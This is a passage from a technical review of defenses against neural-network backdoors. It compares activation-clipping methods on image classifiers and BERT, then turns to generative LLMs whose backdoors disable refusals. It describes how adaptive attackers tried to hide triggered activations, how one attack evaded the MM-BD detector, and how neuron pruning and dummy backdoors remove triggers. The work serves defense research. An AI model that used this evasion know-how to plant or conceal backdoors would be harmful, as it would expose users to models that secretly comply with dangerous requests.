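In the 2022 stress test, the attacker had full control of training and full knowledge of MM-BD. The attacker tried to train a model that kept the target class's maximum margin at an ordinary level while still classifying clean images correctly and assigning triggered images to the target class. At the strongest of three settings, MM-BD no longer detected the backdoor, but clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) also fell somewhat.

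MM-BM still worked on these networks, reducing the ASR to 2.3% on average with a clean accuracy of 85.8%. The attacker had made the margin look normal, but the trigger evidently still depended on activations that the bounds cut off. The chessboard had done the opposite, producing a large margin with nearly ordinary activations. A network's maximum margin is therefore a poor predictor of whether clipping will work on it.

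The attacker in this test, however, was trying to evade the detector and did not directly try to keep activations low. MM-BM's success is encouraging for a defender who faces that attacker, but it is only a weak test of the large-activation premise.

A stronger version of the attack, which also took the other classes' margins into account, produced a network with a clean accuracy of 88.8% and an ASR of 96.0%. MM-BD gave this network a $p$-value of 0.34, well above the 0.05 threshold for reporting a backdoor. Wang and colleagues give no MM-BM result for it, so the 2.3% applies only to the basic version of the attack.

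They also cite computing time as an obstacle. Ordinary training took 35 minutes, while a single pass through the data took 62 minutes for the basic attack and 642 minutes for the stronger one. This is a weak deterrent, because the attacker spends this time only once per network and 642 minutes is less than eleven hours.

MM-BM also did well against an attack that another team had designed to evade defenses that, unlike MM-BM, reconstruct the trigger. The attack uses several triggers that are most effective together. At three poisoning rates, MM-BM reduced the attack's ASR from 82–99.9% to 1.1–3.5%.

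### Hiding the activations

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested MMAC against an attacker who controlled the training process and all the training data, knew both MMAC and MMDF, and could use the defender's clean set. The attacker tried to keep the activations of triggered images below the bounds that MMAC would learn. The test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with the BadNet patch as the trigger. The training set contained a triggered copy of every image from outside the target class.

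The table shows what happened as the attacker put more weight on hiding the activations. Without a defense, the ASR was 100% in every row.

| Relative weight on hiding | Clean accuracy, no defense | ASR after MMAC | ASR after MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 88.7 | 15.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 82.3 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 77.8 | 53.1 | 2.3 |

An ordinary network with this backdoor had a clean accuracy of 91.6%, and its ASR after MMAC was 2.2%. At the highest setting, the attacker therefore gave up almost 14 points of accuracy to get about half of the triggered images past clipping. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method is robust, because a buyer would be suspicious of such an inaccurate network.

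That is convincing for the last two rows but less convincing for the second. In the second row, the attacker lost about three points of accuracy, and the ASR after clipping was seven times as high as for the ordinary backdoor. If a defender measures 88.7% accuracy on 500 clean images, the standard error is 1.4 points. The defender also has no trustworthy network for the same task, so they may not know that 91.6% was achievable.

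It isn't clear how much of the lost accuracy is due to the hiding, either. Adding a triggered copy of nearly every training image could itself reduce accuracy, and the table has no row with the hiding switched off. Wang and colleagues also give no standard deviations for this test, although the results for the chessboard had varied enormously between networks.

MMDF performed much better than MMAC, keeping the ASR below 6% throughout. Since the undefended ASR was 100%, every triggered image that MMDF failed to flag would have received the attacker's label. At the highest setting, it must therefore have flagged about 98% of them. Clipping must still have changed the margins of those images, so the attacker had not brought the activations fully under the bounds. The test doesn't show whether this attacker could have produced a network with completely ordinary activations, or what the attacker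 would have had to sacrifice to do so.

As with the chessboard, a low ASR for MMDF mainly means that it flagged the triggered images. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged images MMDF assigned to their true class.

### A cheaper disguise that changed nothing

Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test on UNIT in 2024, again with the BadNet patch, CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18. Their attacker tried to make each image's activations the same with the trigger as without it. They tested five settings, from no hiding to the strongest hiding, and the squared difference between the two sets of activations fell from 0.111 to 0.0015. Clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.4%, and the ASR without a defense stayed at 100%. UNIT still reduced the ASR to between 0.7% and 1.1% at every setting.

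Cheng and colleagues explain that the triggered activations were still slightly too high and that UNIT's bounds were tight enough to clip them. That may be right, but it is odd that a 74-fold reduction in the difference had no visible effect on the defense, and there are at least two other explanations.

One possible explanation for the 74-fold reduction in the squared difference is that the network shrank all its activations. A ReLU network can halve every activation in a layer and double the weights that read them without changing its outputs. Halving the activations divides the squared difference by four, and shrinking them by a factor of 8.6 would produce the whole reduction. UNIT learns its bounds from clean images in the same network, so the bounds would shrink too, and the trigger would stand out as much as before. *UNIT* doesn't report the size of the clean activations, which would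 show whether this happened.

The other explanation is that an average can be small even when a few values are large. The first layer of this network produces 65,536 values per image. If the average squared difference in that layer were 0.0015, about 25 of the values could rise by 2 each while the rest stayed the same. If either explanation is right, the attacker did not achieve what the test was meant to examine.

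In two further tests, Cheng and colleagues made the trigger more selective. They reasoned that a selective backdoor has to rely more on ordinary features and so might produce more ordinary activations. In the first test, the patch was meant to work only on images from one chosen class. It succeeded on about 98% of those images and on 2% to 3% of images from other classes. UNIT reduced the 98% success rate to between 0% and 4.4% for five pairs of source and target classes.

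The other selective trigger was a picture of a yellow flower that had to appear undistorted. At four of five noise levels, a noisy copy of the flower triggered the backdoor less than 7% of the time. At the lowest level, the network didn't distinguish the noisy flower from the real one. UNIT reduced the ASR to about 1% in each case. Cheng and colleagues infer that even a selective backdoor needs fairly large activations, but they report only accuracy and ASR for these networks, not activations.

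### The same test on text

Yi and colleagues tested BadActs against attackers who trained the model to bring the activations of triggered texts closer to those of clean texts. They tested all four of their triggers on SST-2, a movie-review dataset. The table shows poisoned-sample accuracy (PACC) and clean accuracy after the repair, for ordinary backdoors and these disguised ones.

| Trigger | PACC, ordinary | PACC, disguised | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, disguised |
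|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 81.1 | 75.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Fixed sentence | 68.8 | 67.3 | 83.3 | 83.5 |
| Bible style | 46.3 | 38.4 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| Syntactic | 57.2 | 43.6 | 81.9 | 77.3 |

Yi and colleagues call these drops moderate. That is fair for the fixed sentence, where the drop was 1.4 points, but less so for the syntactic trigger, where it was 13.6 points. SST-2 has only two classes, so the syntactic trigger's PACC of 43.6% means that the attack still succeeded on 56.4% of triggered texts. With this trigger, the disguise also caused the largest loss of clean accuracy after the repair, 4.6 points. Yi and colleagues don't give the accuracy of the undefended networks, so the loss before the repair is unknown.

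Yi and colleagues also found that the overall distance between the activations of triggered and clean texts had shrunk substantially, but certain neurons remained far outside their clean range. They conclude that it is hard to make every neuron look normal at once. This is the most direct evidence in any of these tests that a backdoor may need a few displaced neurons. But a penalty on overall distance can also leave a few outliers because they contribute little to the total. Yi and colleagues don't say how many neurons stayed displaced or whether the attack depended on them.

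The test probably leaves out the BadActs detector. Before the disguise, clean accuracy was 82% to 86%, compared with 88% to 90% for the full method on the same dataset. PACC was identical to the full method's for the two inserted triggers and four to six points higher for the two rewritten ones. One would expect these results if every text were clipped, because the detector catches nearly all inserted triggers but misses some rewritten texts, which then go unclipped. If the detector was left out, the test doesn't show whether counting out-of-range neurons still works once the attacker has reduced the displacement.

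### Does hiding have a price?

The defenders interpret these results to mean that a backdoor needs abnormal activations, so an attacker who suppresses them must damage the network. The MMAC test supports this best, because Wang and colleagues kept strengthening the attack until clipping failed and reported what the attacker had lost by then. The test of UNIT is much less informative because the defense survived every setting.

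But the inventors of each defense designed these tests, and each tried only one way of hiding activations, at a handful of settings. A failed attempt doesn't show that other attempts would fail. In one of the two image tests, the attacker lost about 12 points of accuracy between the weakest and the strongest setting, while in the other the loss was only 1.4 points. Both used a visible patch, the kind of trigger that clipping handles best. Nobody has reported the same test with the chessboard trigger, which got past MMAC on 26% of images even without an attempt to hide its activations.

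Attacks from other teams cast doubt on whether attackers must sacrifice much to evade clipping. UNIT handled Adap-Blend, NARCISSUS and COMBAT worst. *UNIT* reports clean accuracies of 94.2%, 92.7% and 94.0% for their undefended networks, against 94.8% for the patch, so a buyer checking clean accuracy would have noticed little. The three attacks were somewhat less reliable, with undefended ASRs of 83%, 95% and 89% instead of 100%.

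Cheng and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that NARCISSUS and COMBAT work with ordinary activations, but they have not proved it. A defender should still not count on low accuracy to reveal an attacker who has prepared for clipping. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their method rests on empirical observations and that a defense with guarantees would need a better understanding of why backdoors shift activations.

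### Few outside tests

Very few other teams have run these methods, and there seem to be no outside tests of MMAC or UNIT. Recent papers on new defenses usually compare them with pruning and retraining. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) compares its method with eight earlier defenses for image classifiers, none of which clips activations. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues compare theirs with five, and none of those clips activations either, even though their own defense works on activations. In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) list BadActs in an overview of defenses for language models and note that it needs clean data from the model's task, but they don't include it among the six defenses they run.

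This gap matters because defenses often do worse when other teams test them. Amula and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the training images in most of their tests. I-BAU, the retraining method that did well in the 2023 comparison with MMAC, reduced the patch's ASR to 1.8% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 74.1% on Tiny ImageNet. Amula and colleagues remark that results on Tiny ImageNet were considerably worse than those the defenses' inventors had reported with 10% poisoning.

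MM-BM has had two outside tests. It came second in the first IEEE Trojan Removal Competition, according to Wang and colleagues, who give no scores. In the PAD-FT comparison by Xu, Gu and Sakurai, it did much worse against the patch on CIFAR-10 than in the original test. Heavier poisoning might explain that difference, but it can't explain the one for WaNet, because both teams poisoned 10% of the images for that attack. WaNet's success rate after MM-BM was 8.7% in the original test and 20.2% in the later one. On CIFAR-100, the patch's success rate was slightly lower in the later test, at 0.2% compared with 1.5%. These results confirm that MM-BM removes most of these attacks, though less thoroughly on CIFAR-10 than its inventors found.

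### BadActs in other hands

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed outside test of BadActs in *BadLLM-TG*, more detailed than any outside test of the other defenses. BadActs was a baseline for their own defense, which uses a large language model to reconstruct the trigger. They used the same model (BERT-base), four kinds of trigger and poisoning rate (20%) as Yi and colleagues. Three datasets appear in both papers: SST-2, HSOL (offensive and inoffensive posts) and AG News (news articles in four categories). The table gives the ASR after BadActs, with the original figure first and the rerun second. For the syntactic trigger on SST-2, the original figure is the corrected 48.8%.

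| Trigger | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 18.9 / 18.4 | 6.2 / 0.3 | 7.9 / 92.8 |
| Fixed sentence | 31.3 / 50.6 | 10.0 / 16.9 | 1.5 / 73.0 |
| Bible style | 57.7 / 56.8 | 47.3 / 62.8 | 10.5 / 61.8 |
| Syntactic | 48.8 / 82.3 | 46.3 / 39.8 | 11.8 / 57.2 |
| Average | 39.1 / 52.0 | 27.5 / 30.0 | 7.9 / 71.2 |

Over all twelve cases, the average ASR was 24.8% in the original and 51.1% in the rerun. Most of the gap comes from AG News. Without that dataset, the averages are 33.3% and 41.0%, a modest difference for separately trained networks, although the syntactic trigger on SST-2 succeeded much more often in the rerun.

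Both teams also ran ONION on AG News. ONION is an older defense that deletes words if they make a text less predictable. Its average ASR was 69.8% in the original and 69.4% in the rerun, so the two teams' attacks on this dataset were probably similar. The discrepancy in the AG News results therefore seems to come from how the teams ran BadActs or recorded its results. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many clean texts they gave BadActs or how they set the detector's threshold.

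The AG News numbers also look strange. For rare words, the ASR was 83.6% without a defense and 92.8% with BadActs, which would mean the defense helped the attacker. Rare words were also the hardest trigger to remove and the syntactic template the easiest, while on SST-2 both teams found rare words the easiest. The four figures would make more sense if they were the share of triggered texts classified correctly, but this is a guess. Until someone repeats the test, the AG News results are weak evidence against BadActs, and the original claim of about 8% on that dataset remains unconfirmed.

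Even at face value, the rerun's results were better for BadActs than for ONION, which left an average attack success rate of 68.6% over the three datasets. MuScleLoRA, a training method that prioritizes what the model can learn from clean data, did better than BadActs and left 28.0%. Zhang and colleagues' own defense left 14.3%.

In a separate outside test, Hu and colleagues ran the BadActs detector on SST-2. Their AUROCs were slightly higher than the original ones for inserted triggers but lower for rewritten texts, by 5.5 points for Bible style and 16 points for the syntactic trigger.

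## 2025 to 2026: Are backdoor neurons in generative language models few and unusually active?

BadActs clips activations in BERT models that sort texts into classes. Chatbots and other generative language models write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so their backdoors can do more than change a label. A trigger can make such a model insult the user, refuse a harmless request or comply with a dangerous one. Nobody seems to have published a backdoor defense that clips a generative model's activations to bounds learned from clean text. The evidence on whether such a defense would work comes from studies that removed or retrained parts of these models.

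The most similar method is activation capping, which *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies to two generative models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. It limits activations along one direction, a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer, that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant persona. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by about 60% and preserved the models' abilities. This result is encouraging for clipping in general, but activation capping targets jailbreaks and persona changes, not backdoors, and it doesn't limit individual neurons.

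### Choosing neurons by how the trigger changes them

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, studied backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, so that it answers harmful requests when they contain the trigger. Their defense, DeCNIP, weakens neurons whose activation changes when the trigger appears. It works on the MLPs, the parts of a language model that process each token separately. (The other main parts, the attention heads, pass information between tokens.)

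1. Search for a trigger. Starting from exclamation marks, swap tokens until the string makes the model respond to harmful requests much as it responds to ordinary ones.
2. Compute each neuron's mean activation on ordinary prompts and on harmful prompts, and average the two to get $A_{\text{normal}}$. Compute its mean on harmful prompts with the trigger, $A_{\text{trig}}$.
3. Select the neuron if both values are positive and

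$$A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}>\eta\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{A_{\text{trig}}-A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}>\lambda.$$

4. In the matrices whose outputs can be negative, also select neurons whose mean changes sign and moves by more than $\eta$.
5. Multiply the weights of the selected neurons by a small factor $\alpha$.

Depending on the model, $\eta$ was between 1 and 1.5 and $\lambda$ was 0.25 or 0.5. The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another.

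DeCNIP weakened between 0.04% and 0.13% of the neurons. If each output of an MLP weight matrix counts as a neuron, Llama-2-7B has about 836,000, of which DeCNIP weakened roughly 600 to 1,100. The table gives the ASR, in percent, on 712 harmful requests before and after the repair. BadEdit and JailbreakEdit plant the backdoor by editing weights directly, while VPI and SleeperAgent plant it through training.

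| Model | BadEdit | VPI | SleeperAgent | JailbreakEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4 / 6.9 | 87.8 / 15.0 | 87.1 / 1.8 | 74.2 / 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 / 0.7 | 86.5 / 1.0 | 85.7 / 0.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.1 / 5.0 | 26.5 / 4.8 | 36.9 / 7.8 | 21.4 / 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.8 / 0.3 | 87.8 / 0.3 | 82.9 / 1.0 | 28.2 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2 / 2.4 | 78.5 / 4.7 | 82.1 / 1.3 | 24.4 / 0.0 |

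The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 65% to about 3%. (For Qwen3-8B, the paper's summary gives 0.01%, but the individual results average 2.1%.) On the larger Llama-2-70B, the average ASR fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. The results are strong, especially for the two smaller Llama models, where ordinary safety fine-tuning left an ASR above 50%. On Gemma and the two Qwen models, the same fine-tuning left an ASR of only 1% to 3% without selecting any neurons.

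The results support the claim that backdoor neurons are few, with some reservations. Li and colleagues chose $\eta$ and $\lambda$ for each model to keep the share of weakened neurons reasonable, so the 0.1% partly reflects those settings. Some of the selected neurons may belong to the model's refusal mechanism instead of the backdoor. The strings DeCNIP found were mostly gibberish unrelated to the real triggers, and similar searches can find strings that jailbreak a model with no backdoor. Li and colleagues also report an average ASR of 2.5% for the attackers' original triggers, but don't make clear whether they used those triggers only in the test or also to select the neurons.

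The study gives much weaker evidence that these neurons are "unusually active" than its selection rule suggests. It doesn't report how high the activations went, and the rule guarantees only that a neuron's mean activation rose or changed sign, which can happen well inside its clean range. For example, a neuron whose mean rises from 6 to 7.6 qualifies with $\eta=1.5$ and $\lambda=0.25$. But if its activations on ordinary text range from 0 to 12, a cap at 12 wouldn't change it. The rule also excludes neurons whose mean falls from 5 to 1 or from −1 to −8, so it can't show whether triggers raise activations more often than they lower them.

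The same study also found that, in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its activations away from those of other harmful requests and toward those of ordinary ones. This makes clipping look less promising, because if a backdoor works by making a harmful request look harmless inside the model, many of the resulting activations will have values that clean text also produces. There could still be a few extreme values, which a comparison of whole layers can easily miss.

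### Removing a neuron and capping it

DeCNIP's success in stopping backdoors by removing a few neurons doesn't show that those neurons are unusually active, or that capping their activations would be enough.

Suppose a model outputs the attacker's answer when its score exceeds 10. With the trigger present, the rest of the network contributes 8 to the score, and one neuron with a weight of 1 adds its activation. Clipping caps that activation at the neuron's largest value on clean text.

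| Neuron | Clean maximum | Activation without trigger | With trigger | Score with trigger | Neuron removed | Neuron capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 4 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| Rises within its range | 4 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| Rises far above a high maximum | 4 | 0 | 9 | 17 | 8 | 12 |
| Rises far above a low maximum | 1 | 0 | 9 | 17 | 8 | 9 |

Removing the neuron stops the attack in every row, but capping it works only in the last. The always-on neuron doesn't respond to the trigger, which acts elsewhere in the network, but it supplies part of the score that the attack needs. The neuron that rises from 0 to 3 does respond, but stays within the range that clean text produces. Capping can fail even for a neuron that jumps to 9 if its clean maximum is high enough.

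A removal experiment therefore can't distinguish between these neurons. Someone would have to record each neuron's range on clean text, compare it with the neuron's activation when the trigger is present, and then test the cap itself. Language models also have very large activations on ordinary text, so a cap high enough to preserve them may let a trigger through too.

When Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ close to zero, which nearly deletes the selected neurons, the models became much worse at coding and conversation. The neurons evidently also contributed to ordinary tasks, like the hybrid neurons that UNIT's bounds were meant to preserve.

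### Similar changes of unknown size

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) removes a backdoor without locating any neurons. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same purpose as the attacker's, such as disabling refusals, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the known trigger. This also disables the attacker's backdoor. The table shows the ASR before and after the repair for models that were already backdoored when the defender received them. Each test used 99 harmful requests, so 1% is a single request.

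| Model | Random string | Shakespeare style | Question syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.8 / 1.0 | 92.9 / 7.1 | 77.8 / 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.8 / 1.0 | 87.9 / 3.0 | 74.7 / 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 / 0.0 | 86.9 / 1.0 | 54.5 / 0.0 |

Training Llama on refusals without the dummy backdoor left attack success rates between 24% and 88%, so the dummy made a real difference. The style results are harder to interpret because rewriting a request can apparently get past refusals by itself. A Llama model whose only backdoor used the random string also failed to refuse 86% of harmful requests in Bible style, which it had not yet been trained to treat as a trigger.

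Iwahana and colleagues explain the method's success by comparing what different triggers do inside a model. For each trigger $t$, they averaged the change in a layer's activations over 50 prompts to get a list of numbers $\Delta_t$, and then compared two triggers by their cosine similarity:

$$\frac{\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2}{\|\Delta_1\|_2\,\|\Delta_2\|_2}.$$

In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. This is good evidence that backdoors with the same purpose change activations in similar ways, at least when one model learns both, as it did here. The mechanism seems to depend on the purpose, because a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user hardly weakened one that disabled refusals. The defender therefore has to know what the attacker wants.

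Cosine similarity doesn't measure how large the changes are, because it divides by the vectors' lengths. Changes of (0.1, 0.1) and (10, 10), for example, have a similarity of exactly 1. It also doesn't measure how many neurons change. Two triggers could score equally high whether they both change the same single neuron or thousands of neurons in the same proportions.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model with a trigger for "evil" behavior, the trigger sharply increased activity along a direction associated with that persona. But small changes in many neurons can add up to a large change along one direction, as in the example about UNIT's activation plots. Activation capping, which limits activity along a direction, might catch such a change, while caps on individual neurons would probably miss it.

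### A few neurons or many copies?

The strongest evidence against backdoors being concentrated in a few neurons comes from Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. They undid the weight changes from poisoned training in a backdoored Llama-2-7B, one part of the model at a time. The backdoor still worked after they undid all the changes in the attention heads, but undoing all the MLP changes removed it. Undoing the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks, out of 32, did not remove it. The backdoor even survived when they shuffled the MLP changes between blocks.

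They conclude that the MLPs store the backdoor redundantly and that any single block can activate it. The first claim is convincing, but the second seems too strong. If one block were enough, undoing the changes to 12 blocks would not have stopped the backdoor, because 20 altered blocks remained.

Their repair also changes far more of the model than DeCNIP does. They plant several practice backdoors in the suspicious model, find the MLP channels whose weights change strongly and consistently, reset those channels, and fine-tune the model on 200 clean examples. For Llama-2-7B, they reset 3% of the channels, or about 10,600. The average ASR fell from 28% to 2% for backdoors that produce negative responses and from 82% to 7% for backdoors that cause refusals. For the 13B version, they reset 8% of the channels, and refusal backdoors still had an ASR of 26%.

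The two studies don't necessarily conflict. DeCNIP searches every layer for neurons, so it could weaken a few in each of many redundant copies. The backdoors also differ. Those in the DeCNIP study disable refusals, while some of Li and Kim's cause them. But Li and Kim's results suggest that caps in only a few layers would miss much of a backdoor, as they did with some image triggers. Li and Kim selected channels by weight changes, so their study provides no evidence about how active those channels are.

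Studies of attention heads find that the backdoor's effect is more concentrated. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, cut the ASR by about 90% by disabling roughly 3% of the heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports drops of 38% to 60% from disabling single heads in important layers. These results can be consistent with Li and Kim's finding that attention heads don't store the backdoor, because a head that poisoning never altered may still be needed to pass the trigger on to the MLPs, much like the always-on neuron in the table.

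The size of the effect is also open to question. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reproduces the removal results of Yu and colleagues on two models but objects to their measure of success. That measure detects only one fixed response, so a model that begins its unwanted refusal with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" counts as repaired.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) also remove attention heads in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, but despite the title, their model is a BERT classifier for SST-2 movie reviews, not a text generator. They tried six ways of finding heads that matter little for clean text, removed those heads while accuracy stayed above 85%, and then fine-tuned the model. For the syntactic trigger, the best method left 31.7% of negative reviews labeled positive, compared with 41.7% after fine-tuning alone. For the style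 trigger, the figures were 28.1% and 35.4%. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without removing heads lowered the rates to 33.4% for the syntactic trigger and 28.2% for the style trigger, so removing heads added little. One of the six methods removed up to 80% of the heads in the deepest layers, yet the rates were still 37.4% and 33.0%. The study measures neither individual neurons nor the size of their activations, so it offers little evidence on whether backdoor neurons are few and unusually active.

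Parts of a model can also respond strongly to a trigger without contributing to the attack. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin trigger. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that describe a layer's activations as a sum of "features", with only a few active at a time. In the attention part of an 8-billion-parameter model, one feature identified the French trigger perfectly. But deleting the selected attention features didn't reduce the switching, and adding one of them to ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time. In the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output, deleting selected features cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%.

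Capping the attention feature would presumably have done nothing either, however active it was. Antoun and colleagues recorded whether a feature was active, not how strongly, and each feature can combine many neurons. Their results therefore can't show whether the features that did control the switch exceeded their range on clean inputs.

Clipping may not stop a backdoor that switches a model's output to French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads most important for the trigger with the ten most important for the model's ordinary choice of language. The two lists shared three to six heads, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 (shared heads divided by all heads on either list). The backdoor evidently reuses parts that the model needs for writing ordinary French. If the clean data used to set the bounds contains French text,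 the bounds have to allow the activations that French normally produces, and these may be enough for the trigger to work. If the clean data is entirely English, tighter bounds might stop the backdoor, but they could also damage the model's French.
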